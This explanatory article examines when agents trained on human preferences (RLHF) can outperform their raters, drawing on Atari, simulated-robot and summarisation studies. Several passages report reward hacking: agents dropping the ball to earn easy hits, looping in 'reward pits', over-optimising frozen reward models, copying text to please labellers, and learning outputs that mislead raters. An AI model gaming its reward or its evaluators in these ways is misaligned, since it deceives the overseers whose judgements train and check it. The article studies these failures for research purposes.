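# Which task properties let preference-trained agents surpass the people giving feedback

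## What it means for an agent to surpass its raters

Preference training teaches an AI system (the agent) a task by showing people (the raters) pairs of its attempts and asking which is better. Researchers usually call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and AI companies use it as one stage in turning a language model into an assistant. Some agents trained this way become better at the task than their raters, while others only get better at looking good to them. Which happens depends a good deal on the task.

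The best-known early example is a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained Hopper, a single jointed leg in a physics simulator, to do repeated backflips and land upright. They acted as the raters themselves and needed about 900 comparisons, which they made in less than an hour. Nobody on the team could have demonstrated the movement, because a person's backflip does not translate into motor commands for one leg. They could program the goal, however. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team spent two hours writing a scoring rule by hand, and it also produced a backflip, though one "a lot less elegant". The raters contributed the ability to tell, from a second or two of video, which of two tumbles looked more like a backflip.

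### From choices to a trained agent

Christiano and colleagues ran a loop of four steps:

1. The agent attempts the task many times, and a program picks pairs of short clips from the attempts.
2. A rater watches each pair and picks the better clip, or marks the two as equally good. Pairs that the rater cannot compare drop out.
3. The researchers fit a reward model, a neural network that scores clips, so that its scores predict the raters' choices.
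4. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a higher score, adjusts the agent to raise the reward model's score.

The improved agent then produces new clips, and the loop starts again.

The reward model saves human time. An agent of this kind can need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, more than people can grade. Hopper practised for about 70 simulated hours, and the reward model scored nearly all of them without a person watching. But the agent's target is then a prediction of what raters would choose, and that prediction can be wrong.

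Language models go through the same steps with text in place of video. For OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, raters compared two summaries of the same post, and the researchers fitted a reward model to their choices. The researchers then trained the summarising model on the reward model's scores for a million practice summaries, with a penalty to keep it from drifting far from its starting point. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* places preference training between two other stages of a modern language model's training. Instruction tuning comes first and trains the model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check follows preference training and doesn't need raters.

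Fitting the reward model requires a rule that turns scores into predicted choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are the total scores of clips A and B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other.

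Suppose the reward model gives A 2 points and B 1 point. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + e<sup>−1</sup>), or about 73%. The fitting procedure then imposes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and the scores move slightly apart. If the rater picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and the scores move closer together by a larger step. Over many choices, the gap settles where predicted and actual frequencies agree. If raters pick A three times in four, it settles at the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

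The prediction depends only on the gap between the two clips' scores, so adding 100 points to every clip doesn't change it. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so their predicted chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring clip never rises above 95%, however wide the gap.

If a third clip, C, has 0 points, the formula predicts an 88% chance that a rater would prefer A to C, even if no rater has ever compared them, because all three clips sit on one scale. The scale also extends above A. If trial and error produces a clip that scores 4, training will favour it, even if no rater has seen anything so good and no person could have produced it. The clip may not really be that good, because the formula doesn't guarantee that scores still follow the task so far from the examples that raters compared.

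### Why imitation tends to stop at the demonstrator

Imitation learning trains an agent on demonstrations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the agent learns to predict what the demonstrator would do in each situation. It gets a perfect score by copying the demonstrator exactly, including any mistakes, and a move better than the demonstrator's counts as an error.

Behaviour cloning often fails even to match the demonstrator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) identifies distribution shift as its weakness: the clone makes a small mistake, reaches a situation the demonstrator never encountered, and has no example to follow there, so it makes more mistakes. *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (2019) similarly reports that cloned behaviours often did significantly worse than the demonstrations. Its method instead treats each action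 a user chose in those demonstrations as preferred to the other actions available at that moment, and trains on these preferences.

A comparison tells an agent about the goal without prescribing how to reach it. Each comparison rules out every reward function under which the rejected clip would have scored higher, and the agent can pursue a reward consistent with the comparisons in ways nobody has shown it. Even rankings of poor demonstrations can provide this information. According to *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), little imitation research up to then had tried to outperform the demonstrator, but an earlier method that learned from ranked demonstrations did so consistently on Atari games and simulated robots. Its reward model could extrapolate from the order of worse to better demonstrations. Lambert draws a similar contrast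 for language models, in which instruction tuning pushes a model word by word towards one given answer, while preference training works on whole answers and also teaches the model which kinds to avoid.

Imitators sometimes beat the people they imitate. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) lists five reasons why. The first is that when people's answers scatter around the right one, a model fitted to many of them can land closer to it than a typical individual does. The essay also describes a case of tacit knowledge, in which people judge single cases correctly by feel but hold a mistaken theory of the overall pattern. A model that sees enough of their answers can learn the true pattern, and a search through it then finds the best case, which the same people would get wrong if asked directly. Much of the gain in this second example comes from the search, and preference training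 also includes a search.

### Rater's performance and rater's judgement

An agent can surpass its raters' performance, which is how well they do the task themselves, or their judgement, which is how well they tell better outputs from worse. Judgement is usually the higher bar, though that is an assumption to check for each task. An agent surpasses a rater's judgement only by being right where the rater's verdict would be wrong.

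A rater who reads French well but writes it badly can spot the more natural of two French translations of an English letter, even when she could have written neither. An agent trained on her choices may soon write better French than she does, and so surpass her performance. But suppose she believes that *actuellement* means "actually", when it means "currently". Whenever one translation has *actuellement* for "actually" and the other has the correct *en fait*, she picks the wrong one, and the agent learns this mistake along with her sense of what sounds natural. To surpass her judgement, the agent would have to write *en fait* even though she prefers *actuellement*, and her choices on that word will never teach it to do so. The correction has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from other raters who know the word, or from the French text a language model was trained on before preference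 training.

This happened at OpenAI in the work behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which used 60,000 human labels to train a model to summarise. According to OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences*, the labellers preferred sentences copied whole from the original text, so the model learned to copy. Their preference was reasonable, because OpenAI had asked them only to make sure that summaries were accurate, and a copied sentence seldom misstates its source. Still, the model had satisfied its raters without doing what the researchers wanted.

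Two years earlier, OpenAI had warned that its algorithm's performance was only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. The copied summaries and the French letters fit that warning, but it doesn't always hold, because the choices of many raters can contain more information than any one of them has, and because a language model has knowledge of its own.

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed that researchers practise on models that had the potential to outperform some sizeable group of people at one task, and work out how to realise that potential. Her example was GPT-3, then a leading language model. It had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, yet it tended to answer health questions as a random internet user would. In a forum discussion that year, one reader asked whether this kind of work was already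 standard. Cotra replied that she knew of no published work that met a stricter definition, under which the model outperforms "the evaluations" of the people training it as well as their demonstrations.

The nearest candidate was OpenAI's summarising model, whose summaries beat those Reddit users had written for their own posts. But in Cotra's view, the model had not really gone beyond what its raters could evaluate, except that careful quality control and pooled ratings drew better judgments from them than a naive set-up would have.

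Cotra gave AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, as an example of a system whose moves even top players probably could not reliably recognise as good. It learned from wins and losses, which are ground truth, a measure of success that does not depend on raters, so no rater's judgement limited the program. The difficulty arises only in tasks that offer no such measure to train on.

For those tasks, John Wentworth, another participant, expected any project that measured its success by human feedback alone to be useless at best, since an output optimised to look good to people will also look good to the people checking it. He did like one of Cotra's proposals, sandwiching, in which researchers choose a model whose ability lies between those of a less skilled and a more skilled group. The less skilled group trains the model, and the experts take no part in training so that they can test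 it independently. Wentworth gave an 80% chance that nobody would find a general way to make this work without major conceptual progress. Cotra thought too few people had tried for anyone to know. About twenty months later, a review posted under *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* found that not much sandwiching work had followed, although plenty of people were using preference training to make models do particular things. Researchers have since tested the stricter bar more directly, often with a small model in place of the human rater.

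### Which people, and which tasks

Both bars depend on which people are chosen. In the summarising work, Reddit users wrote the reference summaries and hired labellers compared summaries, so a win over the reference summaries shows little about how well the labellers would have summarised. In its plain sense, "surpassed its raters" means doing better than the typical single rater among those who supplied the training choices. The pool's combined verdict is a tougher standard. If five raters each pick the better output 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time, so an agent that is right 80% of the time would be more accurate than each rater but less accurate than the majority. Experts may be a tougher standard still, and they often had no part in the training. Anyone who claims a win over the pool or over experts should say so, because evidence of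 a win over one rater does not establish either claim.

For some tasks, the raters' judgement defines success, so an agent cannot surpass that judgement. If the aim is a story opening that the raters enjoy, an agent can write better openings than they can, but they cannot be wrong about which opening is better. A fair part of what Lambert describes as the work of preference training, such as tone and format, is close to this. Moral questions are harder to place. Charlie Steiner objected in the 2021 discussion that people can disagree about values without either side being mistaken, which would leave sandwiching with no expert answer to aim for. Raters can be wrong once success depends on more than their immediate approval. A publisher who wants openings that other readers will enjoy can find that the raters chose badly, and a rater can decide the same about her own choice after thinking it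 over.

Six questions about a task help to predict which bar, if either, an agent will pass, and a developer can ask all of them before training starts:

- Is judging the task easier than doing it?
- Can raters see whether an attempt succeeded, or only how it looks?
- Does success turn up often enough for comparisons to separate good attempts from bad?
- Do raters err at random, or do they share the same mistakes?
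- What does the pretrained model already know about the task?
- Can the task be divided into parts that people are able to judge?

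## How to show it: games and simulated robots with a known score

To show that a trained agent has surpassed its raters, a developer has to measure both against a standard the raters didn't influence. Games and physics simulators make this easy because a program computes the score, which is why so many experiments on preference training use them.

These experiments showed that people's choices can replace the score as a training signal in many games and on most simulated robots. They are much weaker evidence that agents outperformed their raters, because hardly anyone recorded how well the raters could play. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), which did record this, nine people each played two games of Atari Bowling and then trained an agent, and six of the nine agents beat their own trainers.

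### What a valid test needs

The agent must have no access to the score, or it may learn from that instead of from the raters. Christiano and colleagues covered the score display with a black rectangle in all seven of their Atari games, and in the racing game Enduro they covered the speedometer too. Many simulations also stop an attempt when the agent dies or falls over, and an agent can learn from the stopping alone that falling is bad. To prevent this, the researchers hid the end of each Atari game from the agent, and in the robot tasks they replaced the stop with a penalty that the agent had to learn about.

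Raters who see the score can also pass it on to the agent through their feedback. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot opening a window, and the interface printed each clip's total reward above it as a "soft reference". The volunteers could ignore the numbers, but nobody can tell how much of the agent's success came from their own judgment of the clips and how much from the displayed rewards.

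The human baseline should come from the raters, not from a champion or another group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists details that apply just as well to games: how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, what qualifications they had, how long they were allowed, and how their test differed from the AI's. Practice time also matters a good deal, because an Atari agent in these experiments typically trained for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play, so a rater who has played for five minutes is easy to beat.

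A valid test also includes an agent trained by imitation alone. If that agent does as well as the preference-trained agent, the human comparisons did not improve performance.

The last requirement is a simulated rater, a program that reads the hidden score and always picks the clip that earned more. Researchers train one agent on people's labels (their recorded choices) and another on the same number of simulated labels, then compare the two agents' scores to see how much human judgement helped or hurt. They usually train a third agent directly on the score to measure how much performance is lost by learning from comparisons. Simulated labels take almost no effort to produce, so most published results use them. But a simulated rater cannot play the game and never misjudges a clip, so training an agent only on its labels cannot show whether an agent can surpass its rater.

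All this tests whether an agent surpasses the raters' performance, which is a lower bar than surpassing their judgement. Testing against their judgement also requires knowing how often raters pick the better of two outputs. In a game, the score shows which clip was better. Where there is no score, researchers can create outputs whose relative quality they already know. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared outputs constructed at different levels of quality and picked the better one 66.9% of the time. When they graded outputs against a rubric instead, the better one scored higher only 54.2% of the time. An agent that ranked the same pairs more accurately than the annotators would have surpassed their judgement.

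### Learning from comparisons alone

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues included a hidden score, a simulated rater and an agent trained on the true reward, but no imitation baseline or measured human baseline. Most of the raters were contractors who had a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They compared pairs of one- to two-second clips and spent three to five seconds on each pair, so each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time.

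On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, a human label was between half as useful as a simulated label and equally useful. With 1,400 simulated labels, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before success.

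Human labels clearly worked better than simulated ones on Ant, a four-legged robot that has to move to the right. The instructions told raters to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which helped it learn to move. The simulator's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. The advantage therefore came at least as much from whoever wrote the instructions as from anything the raters noticed themselves.

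The seven Atari games were harder, and Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human labels for each. In most games, agents trained on these labels did as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of simulated labels, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated labels. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never cleared the first level. The researchers suspected that clips of under two seconds were too short for raters to follow. The simulated labels depended only on the points scored in each clip, and the agent trained on them eventually came close to the one trained directly on the score.

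In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true score. The player scores by overtaking cars, and an agent that starts by moving at random almost never overtakes one, so the agent trained on the score learned very little. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. The result depends on the learning algorithm, though. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, later switched to a different algorithm and reached about 1,600 points from simulated labels alone, where the earlier algorithm had scored 0. A change of algorithm could therefore make up for poor exploration, as the human raters had.

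Every human-labelled result in the 2017 experiments comes from a single training run, while the other curves average three or five runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary quite a lot between runs, so the wins on Ant and Enduro are only suggestive.

The famous backflip is weaker evidence than any of these because it had no score. The researchers who supplied the labels also judged the result a success. The same is true of two other behaviours they taught, a simulated cheetah running on one leg (800 comparisons) and a car in Enduro keeping level with the traffic (about 1,300).

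### Nine games and one expert player

Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations. An expert game tester recorded three to nine games of each of nine Atari titles. The agent first learned to copy these recordings, then improved through preference training with up to 6,800 labels per title, so the researchers could compare it with an agent that only imitated the tester.

Preferences helped. The abstract counts seven games out of nine in which the combined method beat imitation, and the results section goes further and excepts only Private Eye, a detective game that needs a lot of exploration. But pure imitation was already known to do badly at most Atari games, so an agent could beat the imitator and still play far worse than the person both had copied. The scores show how often that happened:

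| Game | Tester's average | Tester's best | Agent trained on computer-generated labels | Agent trained on true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 19,844 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 79 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 803 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 99,320 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 34,900 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 74,456 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
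| Q*bert | 89,210 | 99,450 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 101,120 | 500 | 12,400 |

Both agents in the table started from the tester's recordings. Ibarz and colleagues called their agent superhuman in two games, Pong and Enduro. A Pong score is the margin of victory, so the tester lost to the console by eight points on average, and never finished ahead. The agent therefore only had to outscore a losing player. In Enduro the tester was also fairly weak, and starting from the recordings lowered the agent's score from about 1,600 to 1,200.

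The agent also passed the tester's best score in Breakout, though the team didn't claim that result. Its scores there varied widely between runs, depending on whether it discovered how to send the ball through a gap and bounce it around behind the bricks, a trick missing from the recordings. In the other six games it stayed well below the tester. It did worst in Seaquest, a submarine game, where it never learned to come up for air. The penalty for drowning was small, and staying down left more time for shooting.

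These results don't show that agents surpass their raters, for two reasons. First, "superhuman" here means better than the tester who supplied the demonstrations, whereas the human raters were contractors whose own play nobody reported. Second, most of the labels came from a simulated rater that used the game score. No person supplied any of the labels for the results in the table. A program generated about 1,000 per game by marking a clip of the tester's play as better than a clip of the agent's, and the simulated rater supplied the rest. Only the runs with the contractors' labels are direct evidence of what human raters can teach, and Ibarz and colleagues had just one such run for each game and labelling budget.

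### Where human labels did worse

In most of the nine games, the contractors' labels worked about as well as simulated ones. They worked better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about the agent hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent could sometimes get more reward from a model fitted to their choices by dropping the ball, because the game then restarted with one that was easy to hit. The contractors may only have been following instructions. The written guide for the 2017 raters listed hitting the ball first in its advice on Breakout and breaking the blocks second.

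Montezuma's Revenge sends the player through a series of dangerous rooms to collect treasure. The game doesn't deduct points for dying, but the contractors marked deaths down, and the agent became passive. The contractors also tried to help it explore by preferring clips in which it seemed to be heading somewhere promising. Ibarz and colleagues found that this created "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. For instance, an agent rewarded for moving towards a ladder may earn more by backing away and approaching again.

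The contractors also made plain mistakes in 5 to 10% of their labels. To see how much these mattered, the team added random errors to simulated labels at various rates. Error rates of 5 to 10% did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that few labels carry any information. Random errors therefore probably don't explain the failures in Breakout and Pong, where the contractors consistently preferred something other than a high score.

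This is the closest the Atari work comes to testing the higher bar. If an agent does equally well with 5 to 10% of its labels wrong, the reward model has presumably averaged out many of the errors, and it may be right about some of the pairs that a rater got wrong. A simple check would have been to see which clip in each mislabelled pair the finished reward model scores higher, but neither team reports doing this. The agent did, however, learn the preference for hitting the ball.

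Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when the labelling stops. For each game, they froze the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward model's score kept rising while the game score collapsed, which is known as reward over-optimisation. The frozen models had learned from simulated labels, so human error did not cause the collapse. During normal training, the raters would have seen clips of the new behaviour and rated it lower.

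Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar when they gathered all their labels at the start of training. Their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win any, and played rallies that never ended. Anyone who checked only the reward model's score would have missed both failures.

### How far real raters differ from simulated ones

Simulated labels are much cheaper than human ones, so it matters how well they predict the results of using human labels. The most thorough comparison, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority choice became the label. In total, 2,033 people took part.

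For the first 190,000 steps of training, agents with human labels and agents with simulated labels performed almost equally well. Labelling then stopped, and the agents trained for another 310,000 steps on fixed reward models. During this period, the agents with human labels fell behind. On a scale where 1 means as good as training on the true reward, they averaged 0.61 at standing, 0.80 at walking and 0.53 at running, against 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60 with simulated labels. Metcalf and colleagues concluded that the crowd could no longer guide the agent well once its behaviour was close to the target. The timing also fits the Atari results with frozen reward models, because the gap opened after raters stopped correcting the agent.

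Human labels worked better at first. After one round of labels on the same near-random clips, the agent trained on human labels outscored the one trained on simulated labels at all three tasks, by 0.66 to 0.54 at standing and 0.87 to 0.69 at walking. The human raters often called two clips equal. The simulated rater never did, so it chose the clip with slightly more reward even when both showed near-random movement.

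Agreement among the fifty raters is a poor indicator of how useful their labels are. It was low in the first round, when human labels produced the better agents, and moderate in the last, just before those agents fell behind. In the first round, the majority matched the simulated rater on only 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. Ties explain some of the mismatch. But if each person had been right 70% of the time and had erred independently, the majority would have been right on more than 99% of pairs. Either the raters' idea of good movement must often have differed from what the scoring program rewarded, or the program was detecting differences that people could not see. One result supports the first explanation. The agent that the raters trained to "walk" was in fact running, with both feet off the ground at once.

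*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reported a smaller gap in a pilot with six people, where a maze-running agent scored 122.6 with human labels and 134.6 with the true reward. Simulated labels are still the usual choice, though. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) took their labels for two sets of simulated robot tasks from a program that read the true reward, and described this as common practice.

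Where human labels exist, who supplied them matters. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) describes the people who labelled several shared datasets of simulated robot movement as domain experts working to specific criteria. They judged only 100 to 500 pairs of clips per dataset, taken from existing recordings, so no agent had been learning to exploit the labellers' mistakes. Ordinary raters judging an agent as it trains have a harder job.

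Simulated labels can understate a method's performance as well as overstate it. In the experiments in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one competing method did much worse with simulated labels than with human ones. A ranking of methods based on simulated labels can therefore be wrong, and the paper advises against treating simulated and human labels as interchangeable.

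### The few cases where someone measured the raters

Christiano and colleagues nearly collected the missing baseline, the raters' own scores. Their instructions told Atari raters to play the game for five minutes before judging any clips, so that they would understand what they were watching, but the results don't include the raters' scores.

That leaves the bowling experiment as the best direct evidence. Warnell and colleagues had each of their nine trainers play two full games to learn the rules and set a baseline. Each trainer then practised giving feedback for ten minutes and trained an agent for fifteen. The agent's only input was the screen. A neural network learned to predict the trainer's feedback, and the agent always chose the action with the best predicted feedback. On average, the agents passed their trainers after seven minutes and had also passed the published score of a professional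 game tester after fifteen. By then, every agent had at least matched its own trainer.

Several things limit what this shows. Two games are a weak baseline for a beginner, who would surely have improved with fifteen more minutes of practice. The agents' scores also fluctuated during training, so six wins out of nine might have been five or seven if measured at another time. Finally, the trainers marked what they were watching as good or bad instead of comparing clips, so this was not strictly preference training, though it used the same kind of information.

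The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) takes the result as confirmation that the trainers' expertise does not cap the agent's performance. That is fair if expertise means skill at playing, since the agents performed better than their trainers. But the experiment could hardly have tested the trainers' judgement, because they tended to wait until the pins had fallen before they responded, and anyone can see how many pins are down.

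Later, larger studies have measured other things. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, recruited 50 adults to guide agents through bowling, a treasure hunt in a maze and a game of hide-and-seek. Each person also took six cognitive tests, including tests of reflexes and mental rotation, and the 15 people with the highest scores trained better agents. This gives some evidence about who makes a good trainer, but it doesn't show whether an agent played better than the person who trained it.

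Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, turned the same recorded feedback into comparisons between moments a few seconds apart. They fitted one reward model per person and combined the votes of all 50 models on which moments were better. Agents trained on the result beat agents trained on detailed expert-written rewards in two of the three games, even though the people giving feedback had no training in the task. But while those people were giving feedback, the agents also received the game's own reward for finding the treasure or catching the hider, so the ground truth was not hidden from them. The comparison was also with experts' reward functions, not with experts playing the games.

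No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored raters and the agent trained on their preferences on the same task. Such a test would not be expensive. The 2017 team already had hidden scores and contractors who were told to play each game for five minutes, so it needed only to record the contractors' scores.

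## Check whether judging the task is easier than doing it

Raters can teach an agent to outperform them at a task if they can recognise good work that they could not have produced. The evaluation-generation gap is the difference between how well someone can judge solutions and how well they can produce them. Papers on language models usually call it the generation-verification gap. A wide gap helps an agent surpass its raters' performance, but does not help it surpass their judgement.

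### The assumption behind preference training

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assumed that for many tasks people want done, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They left the meaning of "easier" fairly open. It could mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or something similar to the formal notions of difficulty in computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they take.

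Judging a task can be easier than doing it because it takes less labour or because it requires fewer insights. If it only takes less labour, the raters could have done the task themselves with more time, and the agent mainly saves them time. Raters can recognise a solution they would never have found only if judging requires fewer insights than doing.

Leike and colleagues thought that learning from demonstrations would not usually lead to strongly superhuman performance, because it leaves credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to success, to the human. Someone demonstrating the board game Go has to know which moves win, whereas someone judging a finished game only has to see who won. Reinforcement learning then works out which moves were responsible.

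They also named tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, as an exception. Anyone who can tell whether "yes" is the right answer can already answer the question. More generally, someone who judges outputs well can do the task by checking every possible output and keeping the best one. That takes one judgement for a yes-or-no question, but nobody could read every possible forty-word summary.

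Their fix was to ask for an explanation along with the answer, since an explanation is typically easier to check than to come up with. Suppose the question is whether 8,633 is a prime number. A rater who is told only "no" still has to do all the work. "No, because it is 89 times 97" takes one multiplication to check. The fix works less well for a prime number such as 8,641, where the simplest explanation is a list of 24 failed divisions.

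### The analogy with checking a solution

The standard example from computing also uses multiplication. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and gives you the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, as Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei adds Sudoku puzzles and, less formally, the code behind a site like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write even though anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

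Complexity theorists place a problem in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "yes", and in the class P if a computer can quickly find the answer. Most believe that NP contains problems outside P, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems are easy to check but hard to solve.

The analogy is useful but limited. In this theory, "quickly" describes how computing time grows as a problem gets larger, which has little bearing on one person reading one essay. A check in NP is also exact. Multiplying 89 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8,633, and no wrong pair ever passes. Raters do accept wrong answers, and this is the more harmful kind of mistake.

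### Why accepting wrong answers is so costly

Suppose an agent gets a hard problem right 10% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers. In 1,000 attempts, the agent produces 100 right answers and the judge accepts 90 of them. If the judge also accepts 10% of the 900 wrong answers, that adds another 90, so only half of the accepted answers are right. If the judge accepts just 1% of the wrong answers, it accepts only 9 of them, and 90 of the 99 accepted answers are right, or about 91%.

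If *p* is the agent's success rate, *a* the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, then

$$\text{share of accepted answers that are right} = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,f}$$

The table keeps *a* at 90% and varies the other two.

| Agent's success rate | Judge accepts 50% of wrong answers | Judge accepts 10% | Judge accepts 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
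| 1% | 2% | 8% | 48% |
| 10% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 50% | 64% | 90% | 99% |

Rejecting right answers does much less damage than accepting wrong ones, because it only wastes attempts, and an agent can make more. If a judge accepts every right answer but still accepts 10% of the wrong ones, the middle figure rises only from 50% to 53%. If a severe judge accepts just 45% of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones, 83% of the accepted answers are still right.

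The table also shows why a judge who is good enough for an easy task may be useless for a hard one. When the agent rarely succeeds, wrong answers far outnumber right ones, so even a judge who accepts only a small share of the wrong answers can accept more wrong answers than right ones. In preference training, raters compare attempts instead of accepting or rejecting them, so the equivalent mistake is choosing a wrong attempt over a right one. Training can make this mistake more common, because the agent learns to produce what its raters choose, including outputs that mislead them.

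### Summaries that raters preferred to human ones

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that raters can train a model to do a language task better than people ordinarily do. The researchers started with 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its author. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries from hired labellers.

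Labellers preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the Reddit summaries, the figure was 43%. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both. Some of its advantage came from writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, labellers still preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time. They also gave 45% of its summaries the top score of seven out of seven, compared with 23% of the Reddit users' summaries.

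The win over the imitator is the better supported of these results. Both kinds of model learned from the same Reddit summaries, but only the winning kind also learned from comparisons, so it must have learned something from them that it had not learned from the summaries.

The model's win over the human summaries is harder to interpret, because the labellers never wrote a competing set. The Reddit users presumably took little care over theirs, and reference summaries can be very easy to beat. On a separate collection of news articles, the labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. When the researchers asked some labellers to improve a summary with small edits, other people preferred the edited version 84% of the time. The labellers might therefore have written better summaries than the Reddit users did, and perhaps better than the model's.

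Stiennon and colleagues wanted to compare their model with one trained on an equivalent amount of carefully written human summaries, but it was too expensive. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the thousands of hours people spent judging summaries improved the model more than the same time spent writing them would have.

The judging was not especially reliable either. The researchers defined a good summary by their own opinion, trained the labellers to share it and checked on them throughout. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Any gap in this task was between mediocre writing and fairly noisy judging.

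### Tasks where the gap closes

A later experiment on the same Reddit posts shows more directly what the gap depends on. Instead of fitting a reward model, developers can train the agent directly on the raters' choices, with a method called direct preference optimisation. Using a reward model tends to work better, although the direct method should do at least as well, because a reward model can't contain any information about the raters that was not in their choices. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates why.

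Both routes started from the same model and used the same comparisons. For the longer route, the researchers had the agent write 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained the agent on the best and worst of each batch. An AI judge, GPT-4o, preferred the resulting summaries 10 to 12 percentage points more often, and this advantage stayed about the same when the researchers used fewer comparisons.

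Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that a rule for judging can be simpler than a rule for acting, so a network learns it from fewer examples. In their maze example, a reward model has to learn only that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while the agent has to learn which way to turn at every junction. Once the reward model has learned the simple rule, reinforcement learning can search for behaviour that satisfies it. A reward model much smaller than the agent also picked out good summaries about as well as a full-sized one, which suggests that judging summaries was simpler than writing them.

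If this is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is no simpler than doing. The team built two such tasks. In the first, the model summarised each post in two words. This is close to the exception Leike and colleagues described, because such a short output leaves little to plan. The longer route gained only about one percentage point. In the second, the score was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a human reference summary reappear in the same order. Applying that score requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can write it out. The longer route gained nothing on this task, even though the scores still had room to rise.

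These tests concern what networks can learn, and in both, a program or another AI model supplied the preferences. But the two features they isolate are easy to look for in any task. One is that outputs are so short that there is little to get right beyond the answer itself. The other is that raters must already know the answer to judge the output.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the gap itself in language models that check their own work. Their definition needs a generator *f*, which produces answers, and a verifier *g*, which scores them:

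$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f \text{ after filtering by } g) - J(f)$$

*J* is the average accuracy, so the gap is how many percentage points accuracy rises when only the answers with good scores from *g* are kept. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question, using open models mostly from the Qwen and Llama families.

On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model that Song and colleagues tested. The largest model answered 41% correctly, and filtering hardly changed that. The researchers had expected this, because a model that hasn't learned a fact has little to check an answer against.

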